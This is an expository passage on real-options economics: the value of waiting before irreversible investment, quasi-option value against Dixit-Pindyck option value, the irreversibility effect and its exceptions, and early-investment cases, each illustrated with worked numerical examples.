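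The advice to wait until benefits are twice the cost holds only for certain inputs. To use the formula, a firm needs its own estimate of $d$, which can matter as much as the volatility. The formula also assumes that the opportunity never expires. For an option with a fixed end date, such as a patent, McDonald and Siegel knew of no exact solution, and analysts have to work backwards numerically from the last day. Construction delays and the possibility of resale would also change the calculation.

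### Only bad news counts

McDonald and Siegel explain the effect of volatility as for any call option: the firm benefits from a large rise in $V$ and need not invest after a fall. Of these, only the second is a reason to wait, because a firm that has already invested also benefits from a large rise.

Bernanke showed that waiting protects a firm against bad news. In his model, a firm can commit to a project now or wait a period, but waiting raises the cost of construction. The firm should commit now only if that extra cost exceeds the probability that the next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. News that confirms the decision does not affect the calculation. Economists now call this result the "bad news principle", the name Maoz uses in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*.

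If the widget firm builds now, it has an even chance of owning a factory next year that is worth 1,100 but cost 1,600. Avoiding that possible loss of 500 is worth 227 today. By waiting, the firm gives up this year's sale of 200 but saves 145 in interest on the building cost, so delay costs it 55. Subtracting 55 from 227 gives the 173 found above, allowing for rounding.

If the good price is 10,000 instead of 300, the NPV of building rises from 600 to 49,100. The value of waiting rises by the same amount, because a firm that waits will also build if the price is high, so waiting is still better by 173. But if the bad price is 50 instead of 100, waiting is better by 423. More generally, Bernanke concluded that a firm may be right to go ahead with a project whose NPV is small but positive while deferring one whose NPV is arbitrarily large.

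In his account, an outcome is bad if the firm would regret having committed. Any change that makes bad outcomes more likely or worse strengthens the case for waiting, even if it raises the project's average return. Changes among the good outcomes don't affect the case for waiting.

This result assumes that the cost of waiting is fixed. In the widget example, delay costs the firm one sale at a known price, however well things go later. In Traeger's example, improving the good outcome also raises the cost of delay, so it can make acting now the better choice.

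Maoz argues that smooth pasting expresses a trade-off in which delay lowers the present value of both the firm's earnings and its investment cost. By waiting, the widget firm gives up 700 in expected earnings, which fall from 2,200 to 1,500, and saves 873 in expected outlay, which falls from 1,600 to 727. Maoz also shows that the threshold may stay the same when the pattern of profits changes, if the changes affect only sufficiently high profits. This extends Bernanke's point to models in which profits move continuously.

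Bernanke added that the uncertainty must be of a kind that waiting will soon reduce. He compares an investor's beliefs to an urn of marbles, in which the share of white marbles is her estimate of the chance of a good year. She adds a white marble after each good year and a black one after each bad year. An investor with 3 white marbles out of 5 and another with 300 out of 500 both put the chance of a good year at 60 per cent. After one bad year, the first lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, while the second barely changes hers. Bernanke proved that an investor with fewer marbles will hold less irreversible capital than one with more, even when both estimate the same odds.

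He used this to explain slumps in investment. In his example, energy-exporting countries unexpectedly form a cartel, and firms elsewhere have to choose between energy-intensive and energy-saving machines. Because nobody knows how long the cartel will last, either choice could turn out to be a mistake. Investment can therefore collapse even though buying machines seems better than leaving resources idle.

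### Are the two option values the same?

The widget firm's Dixit-Pindyck option value is 173. This is the value of choosing between investing now and investing later with learning, minus the value of choosing between now and never. The firm's quasi-option value, the gain from learning once it has decided not to build this year, is 227. Waiting and watching the price is worth 773 today, while waiting without watching it has an expected gain of 600 next year, worth 545 today.

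Fisher, who had introduced quasi-option value with Arrow, nevertheless argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997, published as an article in 2000) that the two concepts are equivalent. He hoped this would give environmental economists a "license" to borrow the larger body of results on investment, including the pricing of call options.

In the notation for the wild land, $V(1)$ is the value of acting now, $V^l(0)$ the value of waiting with learning and $V^p(0)$ the value of waiting without it. Fisher wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value as

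$$\max\{V(1),\,V^l(0)\}-\max\{V(1),\,V^p(0)\}$$

He then cancelled the terms common to both parts, which left $V^l(0)-V^p(0)$, the quasi-option value. But that step is valid in general only if waiting is at least as good as acting in both parts. For the widget firm, the first maximum is 773, from waiting, and the second is 600, from building now. The correct difference is 173, but cancelling the terms gives 227.

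Fisher also changed the comparison. Dixit and Pindyck compare acting now with never acting, whereas Fisher's second maximum lets the firm act later without learning anything. Before the cancellation, his expression measures the unconditional value of information, which Hanemann had already distinguished from quasi-option value.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in the proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, $V^p(0)-V(1)$, which is what a firm gains or loses by delaying if it learns nothing. For the widget firm, the quasi-option value is 227 and the postponement value is −55. The postponement value can be negative, so it is not an option value, since no one has to use an option that makes them worse off. Fisher conceded in 2005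 that the Dixit-Pindyck value and quasi-option value are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, read Fisher more charitably. They suggest that he had in mind a planner who would leave the land wild for now even if she expected to learn nothing, in which case his cancellation is correct. Mensink and Requate had in mind an investor who would build at once if she expected no news, and for her the two values differ unless waiting costs nothing.

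Even for the first kind of planner, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt's algebra also requires that waiting without learning be worth no more than giving up the project for ever. Their closing summary omits this condition, but it matters whenever a project will become more attractive with time.

Traeger gives a formula that covers every case:

$$\text{DPOV}=\text{QOV}+\text{SOV}-\max\{\text{NPV},0\}-\min\{V^l(0)-V(1),\,0\}$$

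Here DPOV is the Dixit-Pindyck option value, and QOV and SOV together make up the full value of waiting. The formula subtracts the value the firm could have had if it could only invest now or never. If waiting is worse than acting now, the last term cancels the shortfall, so the result is zero rather than negative.

Varying the cost of the widget factory illustrates the main cases. In the last row, the factory costs 2,300 to build this year and will cost 2,000 next year.

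| Cost | NPV | SOV | QOV | Value of waiting | DPOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 909 | 45 | 955 | 0 | build now |
| 1,600 | 600 | 545 | 227 | 773 | 173 | wait |
| 2,200 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | wait |
| 2,300, then 2,000 | −100 | 182 | 409 | 591 | 591 | wait |

The two option values are equal only at a cost of 2,200, where a firm that expected no news would gain nothing by building in either year. Quasi-option value is larger in the first two rows and smaller in the last, where the Dixit-Pindyck value also includes the gain from the lower building cost.

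The 2015 paper cites cases like the last row as evidence that Hanemann was wrong to say that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. The objection depends on equating the value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value. In the last row, the prospect of learning raises the value of the whole decision from 182 to 591. That gain of 409 is the value of information, and it equals the quasi-option value, so Hanemann's limit holds.

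The same paper restates both concepts in terms of financial options. The Dixit-Pindyck value is an option's time value, the amount by which the option is worth more than its holder would get by exercising it at once. Quasi-option value is the value of a call or a put, whichever is smaller. At a cost of 1,600, a firm without news would build next year, so news helps only by preventing a bad investment. This is worth as much as a put, the right to sell the factory next year for 1,600. A firm without news would not build at a cost above 2,200, so there news helps only by revealing a good investment, which is worth as much as a call.

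This makes quasi-option value largest when the project is finely balanced, and the paper concludes that quasi-option value is of little use in practice. One complaint is that it leaves out the revenue the firm gives up this year by waiting. If this year's widget sold for 300 and nothing else changed, the Dixit-Pindyck value would fall from 173 to 73, but the quasi-option value would still be 227. Another complaint is that quasi-option value needs a fixed date for the later decision, and many opportunities have none. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler rule, but thinks that quasi-option value and simple option value together explain more, because they separate the cost of delay from the gain from learning.

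Both values lead to the same decision if the analyst uses each correctly. If she uses the Dixit-Pindyck value, she should wait whenever it is above zero and otherwise follow the plain NPV rule. If she uses quasi-option value, she should follow Traeger's rule, which adds the simple option value. Mixing the two rules can lead to the wrong decision. The widget factory's NPV of 600 exceeds both its Dixit-Pindyck value of 173 and its quasi-option value of 227, so an analyst who used either number as a hurdle would build the factory a year too soon.

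## Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

The canal, the wild tract and the widget factory were irreversible yes-or-no decisions, and for those the prospect of learning can only favour waiting. But many irreversible actions come in degrees. A country decides how much carbon dioxide to emit this year, and a household decides how much of its wealth to spend. For choices like these the irreversibility effect can fail, and the prospect of learning can even favour emitting or spending more now.

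Suppose two planners have the same options, payoffs and beliefs, but one expects a good survey before her second decision and the other expects a poor one. The good survey is more informative, meaning that anyone, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it as with the poor one. The irreversibility effect holds if the planner who expects the good survey takes no more of the irreversible action today than the other does.

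Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that the prospect of learning always favours caution when the action is all-or-nothing and permanent. He used Arrow and Fisher's argument that news is no help to someone who can no longer change course, but his proof also covers surveys that leave some doubt and doesn't require the payoffs of the two periods to be additive.

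The prospect of learning is certain to favour caution only if the action is permanent. Suppose that developing a tract brings 2.5 in the first period and then, with equal probability, a gain of 2 or a loss of 8. Wild land yields nothing, and the planner can restore developed land for 4. If she expects no news, developing is worth −0.5, so she leaves the land alone. If she expects to learn the outcome, she can develop now and restore the land only in the bad case, which is worth 1.5. Waiting for the news and developing only in the good case is worth 1, so the prospect of learning leads her to develop immediately.

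Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, reached a similar conclusion for land that a planner can partly develop. If she can restore developed land at a fixed cost per hectare, the prospect of better information may lead her to develop either more or less at the start.

In general, the prospect of learning favours the option whose value it raises more. In the example, it adds 2 to the value of developing and 1 to the value of leaving the land wild, so it favours developing. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, express the correction for learning as the difference between the two options' gains. When development is permanent, learning adds nothing to its value, so the whole correction is the quasi-option value of the wild land.

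### Epstein's condition

When the action comes in degrees, the planner also needs to know how learning changes the value of taking slightly more of it. Let $x_1$ be the amount she takes now and $x_2$ her later choice, which $x_1$ may restrict. Let $\xi_i$ be the probability she gives to each possible state of the world $z_i$ when she makes the later choice. The best she can then expect is

$$J(x_1,\xi)=\max_{x_2}\sum_i \xi_i\,U(x_1,x_2,z_i)$$

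Epstein's condition concerns $\partial J/\partial x_1$, the value of a little more of the first action, and how it varies with her beliefs $\xi$:

- If it is concave in $\xi$, the prospect of better information lowers the best $x_1$ or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is convex in $\xi$, the prospect of better information raises the best $x_1$ or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular information she expects.

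A concave function has a graph that bends downwards, like that of a square root. Spreading out its inputs without changing their average lowers its average output. Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner might end up with, while their average stays equal to what she believes today. So if $\partial J/\partial x_1$ is concave in her beliefs, a planner who expects better information values a small increase in the action less, and she takes less of it.

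One of Epstein's examples falls on the cautious side. A planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The payoffs of the two periods add up, and the second period's payoff depends only on how much land is then under road. Each extra hectare of road is worth less than the one before. If $v'(x_1,z_i)$ is the second-period value of one more hectare of road when the planner has already built $x_1$, then

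$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1}=\min\Big\{0,\ \sum_i \xi_i\,v'(x_1,z_i)\Big\}$$

plus the first-period benefit, which does not depend on later beliefs. The minimum of zero and a straight line is concave, so the planner who expects better information paves less.

Suppose the first hectare of road is worth 60 in the first period and, with equal probability, 80 or 0 in the second, and each further hectare is worth 1 less than the one before. If the planner expects no news, she paves 50 hectares at once. If she expects to learn which case she is in before the second period, she paves 40. Paving an extra hectare early makes no difference to the second period in the good case, because she would have built more road by then anyway, but in the bad case she cannot remove it. Epstein notes that better information affects her first decision only if some possible news would make her want more road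 than she has and other news would make her want less.

In his savings example, the prospect of learning can lead a household to save either more or less. The household divides its wealth across three periods. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, it may learn something about the return on those savings. Because spending is irreversible and saving keeps options open, one might expect the household to save more in the first period if it will learn more.

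Epstein found that whether the prospect of learning favours caution depends on the household's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra unit of spending loses value as spending rises. At a relative risk aversion of 2, a 1 per cent rise in spending lowers the value of an extra unit by about 2 per cent. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 1 would be indifferent between taking and refusing a gamble with an even chance of doubling or halving everything they consume, and anyone with a higher figure would refuse it.

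The next table applies his formula to a household with 100 to spend over three periods, which it values equally. Savings from the first period keep their value, while savings from the second are equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter.

| Relative risk aversion | First-period saving, no news expected | First-period saving, return known before second decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
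| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The household in the last row spends more now when it expects to learn more later, although it can never take the spending back. News would help it manage its savings better, which makes savings more useful and gives it a reason to save more. But the household also expects to be better off later, so it has less need to save. This reduced need to save is the stronger effect whenever relative risk aversion is above 1.

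### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked the same question about a product that may turn out to be harmful. People consume an amount $c_1$ now and $c_2$ later. A fraction $\delta$ of the first amount remains toxic, and each unit of the accumulated stock does damage $x$, which is unknown at first. Total welfare is

$$u(c_1)+v\big(c_2-x(\delta c_1+c_2)\big)$$

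Prevention here means consuming less of the product in the first period. Gollier and colleagues asked whether scientific progress is a reason to start prevention early, as the precautionary principle in international environmental law might suggest, or to postpone it until the science is clearer.

Their answer depends on two properties of the function $v$, which measures the welfare people get from consumption. Absolute risk aversion, $A=-v''/v'$, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, $P=-v'''/v''$, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save in advance. Gollier and colleagues found that better information leads to earlier prevention only if

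$$P\ge 2A$$

Risk aversion and prudence matter because better information affects people in two ways. It lets them choose $c_2$ more wisely, so they expect to be richer and feel freer to consume now. This effect is stronger the more risk-averse they are. But reacting to news also makes their future exposure to the product depend on that news, so the future is more variable as seen from today. Prudent people respond by consuming less now.

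With constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$, $A$ is $\gamma/c$ and $P$ is $(\gamma+1)/c$. The condition becomes $\gamma+1\ge 2\gamma$, or $\gamma\le 1$, the same dividing line as in Epstein's savings problem. Prudence is three times risk aversion at $\gamma=0.5$ but only one and a half times at $\gamma=2$. Gollier and colleagues report that econometric estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds would require a value of about 30. Many plausible values of $\gamma$ are therefore too high to meet the condition.

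Meeting the condition guarantees earlier prevention if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if $v$ makes $1/A$ linear in consumption. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for any other $v$, better-informed people would consume less now under some risks and more under others.

So far, the toxic stock has not been strictly irreversible, because people could reduce it later by choosing a negative $c_2$. When Gollier and colleagues ruled that out, they found that irreversibility reinforces precaution in the cases where their condition guarantees precaution. In a numerical example with $\gamma$ at 0.5, people who expected no information consumed 10 in the first period. People who expected a signal that would make one of two damage levels 70 per cent likely consumed 4 if they could reduce the stock later, and less than 2 if they could not. With $\gamma$ at 2 and the stock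 irreversible, consumption first fell slightly and then rose as information increased.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Climate policy involves two irreversible commitments: warming from gases that stay in the air for a century or more, and money sunk in cutting emissions. Kolstad (1996) weighed these against each other in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less now to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting capital.

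Suppose a government can cut emissions at a cost of 40 this decade and 60 in the next. The climate is equally likely to be sensitive to emissions or not. If it is sensitive, emitting does damage of 80 this decade and 200 in the next. If it is not, emitting does no damage. Without new information, the government would cut in the next decade whatever it does now, because cutting then costs 60 and avoids expected damage of 100. The expected total cost is therefore 100 whether it cuts or emits now. If scientists find out between the decades whether the climate is sensitive, the government can skip the next decade's cut if it is not, which saves 30 on average.

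Either choice could instead be irreversible. Cutting emissions now might require a plant that costs the full 100 at the start and nothing to run. Or, if the climate is sensitive, emitting this decade might cause damage of 200 that later cuts could not reduce. Without new information, each option still has an expected cost of 100, but learning no longer helps after an irreversible commitment.

| What is irreversible | Saving from learning if the government cuts now | Saving from learning if it emits now | Better choice |
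|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | equal |
| Spending on the plant | 0 | 30 | emit |
| Damage from emissions | 30 | 0 | cut |
| Both | 0 | 0 | equal |

The uncertainty is the same in every row, so it is no reason to favour one course over another. The government has to find out which commitment is larger and harder to reverse.

According to Gollier and colleagues, precautionary cuts stop being optimal in Kolstad's model when governments cannot scale back their pollution control in the next period. In *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation*, Kolstad compared the two irreversibilities in a model of a growing economy and found no significant effect from the accumulation of gases and a small one from capital sunk in pollution control. These results suggest that the prospect of learning is a weak argument for delaying some investment in pollution control, although the expected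 damage may still justify a great deal of that investment.

In a 2000 paper, Pindyck modelled a government choosing when to adopt an environmental policy with a sunk cost. He found that greater uncertainty generally favours adopting it later, because adoption commits the government to the whole cost at once, whereas another year of inaction adds only a year's emissions. But this reasoning depends on damage building up gradually. If one more year could push an ice sheet past the point of recovery, inaction would also be a large commitment.

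The effect can also fail for reasons other than sunk capital. Gollier and colleagues report that Ulph and Ulph (1997) found exceptions in what they called a textbook model of global warming, where irreversibility sometimes means that emissions should be higher today.

Learning can raise emissions even without sunk capital. Suppose the value of emitting an extra tonne starts at 60 in each of two periods and falls by 1 with each tonne emitted in that period. The damage is either zero or the square of total emissions, with equal probability. A planner who expects no news emits 20 tonnes in each period. If she will learn the damage before the second period, she emits 30 tonnes in the first, then 60 if emissions are harmless and none if they are harmful. She emits more at first because she can stop in the bad case, before the total grows large.

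The effect reverses if the damage is 1.5 times the square of total emissions, with a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 times the square. The planner then emits 5.8 tonnes in the first period if she expects no news and 5.3 if she expects to learn. If she learns that the damage is the higher figure, she would like to remove some of the gas she has already emitted, but she can't.

Exact conditions are hard to derive once gases accumulate, so economists have often used simulations. Gollier and colleagues note that William Nordhaus and others found that learning had little or no effect on the best policy, and suggest that this may be because many climate models assume a $\gamma$ of 1, the value at which learning makes no difference unless some constraint binds. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, teaches methods that use neural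 networks to solve models too large for traditional techniques, including models in which planners learn how sensitive the climate is.

### What "waiting" commits

In the land example, waiting meant leaving the tract as it was. In climate policy, people also use "waiting" to mean continuing to burn coal, which changes the atmosphere every year. The word can therefore make an option seem to involve no commitment when it does.

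Fisher and Hanemann analysed a case in which the irreversible step is failing to act. When sewage feeds algae in a lake, the trout may disappear. If an authority treats the sewage and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can stop the treatment. If it delays, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may not return even when the water is clean again. Here the value of keeping options open favours immediate action. However, the authority may not recover the money it spends on the treatment plant, so a full comparison has to include both that expense and the possible permanent loss of the trout.

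An analyst can avoid the problem by describing each option by what happens in the meantime. For the lake, she would compare "build the plant this year" with "discharge sewage for another year". She can then ask what the authority could still change after each one if the news were bad, and at what cost.

### Are the exceptions only technical curiosities?

A defender of the irreversibility effect could reply that the failures depend on unusual assumptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives this view some support. Its analytical and numerical results suggest that the effect holds more widely, and Epstein's condition applies to more problems, than economists had recognised. These problems include some in which the total payoff is not the sum of each period's payoff. The paper also finds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility.

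That last condition is useful, but it may not hold. In *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, De Lara (2018) similarly showed that a decision-maker should take less of an action today if taking more would reduce the value of future information. After reviewing many models in the literature, he concluded that only a restricted class of preferences seems to guarantee the precautionary effect for every possible signal. Gollier and Treich likewise write that the advice to keep more flexibility under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because there are other effects too.

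The exceptions also arise in ordinary situations. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods. In Epstein's savings problem, this reluctance is the same as high relative risk aversion.

In another of his examples, a firm orders machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later, when it knows more. If workers cannot easily replace machines, the prospect of better information leads the firm to order more machines, even though it cannot cancel the order. The extra machines let it make good use of more workers if the price turns out to be high.

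The exceptions vary in importance. In the savings table, the household with a relative risk aversion of 2 changed its saving by less than 1 out of 100, while the planner in the first emissions example raised her emissions by half.

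## When does it pay to invest early despite uncertainty?

The widget firm had good reason to wait because it could build later at the same price, could never resell the factory, and would have a working factory as soon as it invested. It would also learn the price of widgets whether or not it built, and owning a factory would open up no further opportunities. If any of these assumptions changes, uncertainty can become a weaker reason to wait, and sometimes a reason to invest now.

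### Buying later and selling later

A firm that buys a machine today gives up a call, the option to buy the same machine later. If the machine can be resold, the firm also gains a put, the option to sell it. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, built a two-period model around this exchange. A firm buys capital at a price $b$, learns how strong demand is, and can then buy more or sell some, though perhaps at worse prices. Let $N$ be the expected present value of what the last machine earns if the firm never buys or sells again. The firm should keep buying until

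$$N=b-\gamma P+\gamma C$$

where $P$ is the value of the put on that machine, $C$ is the value of the call, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The plain NPV rule stops at $N=b$ and so leaves out both options.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and earns 8 this year. Next year it will be worth either more or less than 100 to the firm, by the same amount and with equal probability. Ignoring interest, the NPV of buying now is 8, whatever that amount is. The table shows how much better it is to buy now than to wait.

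| Price to buy next year | Resale price next year | Advantage of buying now, spread of 10 | Advantage of buying now, spread of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3 | −7 |
| 110 | 90 | 8 | 8 |
| 130 | 90 | 8 | 18 |

In the top row, the firm can never resell but can always buy at today's price. This is the usual case for waiting, and a wider spread strengthens it. In the bottom row, the machine will cost too much to be worth buying later even if the news is good, so the call is worthless. The put is worth 10 when the spread is 30, because the firm can sell the machine for 90 if it turns out to be worth only 70. Here, greater uncertainty favours buying now. In the middle row, the call and the put cancel out.

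Abel and colleagues conclude that irreversibility alone doesn't create a reason to wait. It removes the option to sell later (the put), but the firm has an option to buy later (the call) only if the investment will still be available. If the firm can neither sell nor buy next year, both options are worthless and the plain NPV rule is correct, as it was for the firm whose building permit lapsed overnight.

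Abel and colleagues also generalise Bernanke's result that only bad news affects the decision to invest. In the middle row, the bad outcome could fall from 70 to 40 without affecting the decision, because the firm would sell for 90 in either case. The good outcome could rise above 130 without affecting it either, because a firm that had waited would then buy for 110. Under what they call a "Goldilocks principle", the decision depends only on the details of news that is neither good enough to make the firm buy nor bad enough to make it sell. Bernanke's version applies when a firm can't resell but can always expand at today's price.

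Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, extended the model to continuous time. In their version, the purchase price of capital can rise, for instance because other firms are using up the best land, and the resale price can fall as machines become obsolete. In one example, a unit of capital costs 3 and resells for 1, and the volatility of demand is 40 per cent. If both prices stay fixed, the firm should expand when its demand index reaches about 6.6. If the purchase price rises by 20 per cent a year, the threshold drops to about 3.1.

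The resale price has much less effect. If it falls by 20 per cent a year while the purchase price stays fixed, the threshold rises only from 6.6 to 6.7. With both prices fixed, the firm would sell only if the index fell to about 0.1, which is so far away that the terms of sale hardly matter today. Such a firm should therefore pay more attention to the future cost of investing than to what it could recover by selling.

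If a firm can resell capital at any time for what it paid, timing is no longer a problem. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) shows that the firm should invest whenever the project's current earnings cover the cost of holding the capital, and sell when they don't. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the firm should own a machine costing 100 in any year when the machine earns more than 10, whatever it may earn later.

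### Why hesitant firms may own more capital

Firms that cannot resell capital buy less at any given moment, but they don't necessarily own less on average. *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1995) studies a firm that can buy capital at a fixed price but never sell it. The capital never wears out, and demand for the firm's product grows over time, with random rises and falls.

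Because its investment is irreversible, this firm requires a higher return before it buys capital, which Abel and Eberly call the user-cost effect. But when demand falls, the firm is stuck with the capital it bought when demand was higher, which they call the hangover effect.

Suppose demand in three successive years is 100, 140 and 90. A firm that could freely buy and sell machines would own one per unit of demand, or 110 on average. A firm that can't sell machines, and so builds up to only 90 per cent of that number at any level of demand, would own 90, then 126, then 126 again, an average of 114. If it built up to only 85 per cent, its average would be about 108.

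In Abel and Eberly's model, the expected capital of the firm that cannot sell, divided by that of a firm that can, approaches

$$\kappa=C\left(1+\frac{s^2}{2\alpha}\right)$$

$C$ is the user-cost effect, not the call above, and is always between 0.37 and 1. The term in brackets is the hangover effect, which depends on the volatility of demand, $s$, and its growth rate, $\alpha$. Abel and Eberly consider only cases where demand grows fast enough to keep this term below 2.

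They give two examples with an interest rate of 10 per cent. If demand grows by 2.5 per cent a year with a volatility of 20 per cent, $C$ is 0.67 and the hangover term is 1.80, so the firm that can't sell owns 20 per cent more capital in the long run. If demand grows by 9 per cent with a volatility of 42 per cent, the figures are 0.43 and 1.98, and that firm owns 14 per cent less. Greater uncertainty can raise or lower the ratio, and the direction may depend on whether the economist holds the mean or the median of demand constant while increasing the spread.

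Given Abel and Eberly's result, a large stock of irreversible capital doesn't prove that firms ignored the value of waiting. But the result isn't a reason to invest early, because the hangover consists of machines the firm would be better off selling but can't. The hangover is probably smaller in practice than in their model, because real machines wear out and a firm can shrink by not replacing them.

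### When building takes time

A power station takes years to build, so a firm that waits for high electricity prices before starting will miss some of the years when prices are high. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) added such a delay to a standard model of irreversible investment and found that greater uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner.

Suppose a station costs 100 to build and the licence to run it ends after six years. It would earn 30 in the first year. At the start of the second year, the firm learns what the station would earn in each remaining year. With moderate uncertainty, this is equally likely to be 60 or nothing. With high uncertainty, it is equally likely to be 120 or a loss of 60, but the firm can avoid that loss by leaving the station idle. Without idling, the average is 30 a year in both cases. The table ignores interest.

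| Construction time | Uncertainty | Value of starting now | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | moderate | 80 | 100 | wait |
| None | high | 230 | 250 | wait |
| One year | moderate | 50 | 70 | wait |
| One year | high | 200 | 190 | start now |

Waiting always gives the firm an even chance of avoiding a wasted outlay of 100, which is worth 50. If the station is ready at once, waiting costs the firm the first year's earnings, a known 30. If construction takes a year, waiting instead costs it the earnings of one later year. These are zero in the bad case, when the station would stand idle, and 60 or 120 in the good case, depending on the level of uncertainty. The expected cost of waiting therefore rises from 30 to 60 as uncertainty increases, while the benefit stays at 50.

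The strength of this effect depends on how long construction takes. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model so that he could solve it with algebra. He found that greater uncertainty reduces investment when construction is short. When construction is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, and the longer the construction, the wider the range over which it rises. In the power station example, by contrast, greater uncertainty encourages investment only when uncertainty is already high, once the bad outcome can't get any worse for the firm. So construction time can reverse the usual advice, but it is hard to say in general at what level of uncertainty this happens.

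According to *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, a firm should build at the same date and on the same scale as it would if it knew the future, provided that construction takes longer than a certain threshold and the discount rate is zero.

### Learning that requires a first step

Freeman argued that some information about land arrives only if someone develops it, which Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning. Arrow and Fisher had assumed independent learning, in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman, and with Miller and Lad, who made the same point separately, that dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

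Suppose a government that develops all of an offshore oil field is equally likely to gain 60 or lose 80, and the gain or loss is proportional to the share developed. Developing the whole field at once is worth −10. If only drilling can reveal how much oil there is, a government that waits learns nothing and gets nothing. But if it can find out by developing 5 per cent of the field, it expects to lose 0.5 on that part and has an even chance of gaining 57 on the rest, so the test is worth 28.

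The value of the test depends on how much of the field the government has to develop. If it had to develop half the field to learn the answer, the test would be worth only 10. If it had to develop all of it, the information would come too late to use. Fisher and Hanemann note that Freeman assumed any development, however small, reveals everything. They expected that developing more would often reveal more, so the best first step might be larger than a token one but smaller than the whole tract.

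They also doubted that dependent learning is common in the decisions for which economists use quasi-option value. Exploratory wells off the California coast reveal whether there is oil. But the main uncertainty about wild land usually concerns what development would destroy, such as plants with medicinal uses, and biologists can study those plants without clearing the land. In the oil example, a survey that gave the same answer without development would be worth 30 before its cost, so the government should prefer the survey to the test if the survey costs less than 2.

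This seems the right way to settle the dispute, because whether uncertainty favors investing early or waiting then depends on a fact about each case. Someone who says "we can only learn by doing it" should have to show that no cheaper source would provide the same information.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981) studied projects that a firm pays for in stages, such as research and exploration. Each stage reveals more about whether the project will succeed. The firm earns nothing until the end, but it can stop at any stage. They showed that it can be right to start such a project even if its NPV would be negative if the firm had to commit to every stage in advance.

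For example, a company can spend 10 on a trial that shows whether a drug works, and then 50 to bring it to market. The drug has a 20 per cent chance of working, and would then earn 150. If the company commits to both stages, it spends 60 for an expected return of 30, an expected loss of 30. If it can stop after a failed trial, it spends 10 for a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100, an expected profit of 10. Greater uncertainty makes the trial more attractive. If the drug instead had a 10 per cent chance of earning 300, the expected return would still be 30, but the expected profit from running the trial first would rise to 15.

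The order of spending matters as much as the option to stop. If the trial cost 50 and the launch 10, the total would be the same, but the company would lose 22 on average by starting. The gain also depends on the company stopping when a trial fails. If it launched a quarter of the drugs that failed, the average gain would fall to zero.

### Opportunities that an early investment creates

An early investment can also create a growth option, which is a later investment opportunity that the firm would not otherwise have. A firm may accept a loss on a first plant to get one. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998) modelled a market in which investing early makes a firm a stronger competitor later, for instance by lowering its costs, so it wins a larger share if demand grows. They found that greater uncertainty can favour early investment if this advantage is strong enough, even though uncertainty also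 makes the option to wait more valuable.

Suppose a first plant loses 10. Next year, the whole market will be worth 120 or 80, with equal probability, and it will cost 60 to expand into it. A firm that already has a plant would win 60 per cent of the market, and a latecomer 30 per cent. The early firm expands only in the good case, for a gain of 12, so its growth option is worth 6, less than the loss on the first plant. If the market will instead be worth 180 or 20, again with equal probability, the early firm gains 48 in the good case. The growth option is then worth 24, and the early investment is worth 14 overall. A latecomer wouldn't expand even if the market were worth 180, because its share would be worth only 54.

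If a latecomer could win half the market, it would also expand when the market is worth 180, for a gain of 30. Waiting would then be worth 15, and the first plant would add only 9 to the firm's prospects, which is less than the 10 the plant loses. If a latecomer could do as well as an early investor, the first plant would add nothing, and the firm would simply lose the 10. The decision therefore depends on how much more the firm could gain next year with the plant than without it.

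*Real Options*, on investment in telecommunications, defines a project's full value as its ordinary NPV plus the value of the options that come from managing it actively. An analyst can easily add a growth option to the value of investing now without also counting the option to wait that the firm gives up, and will then favour early investment too often.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting with AI

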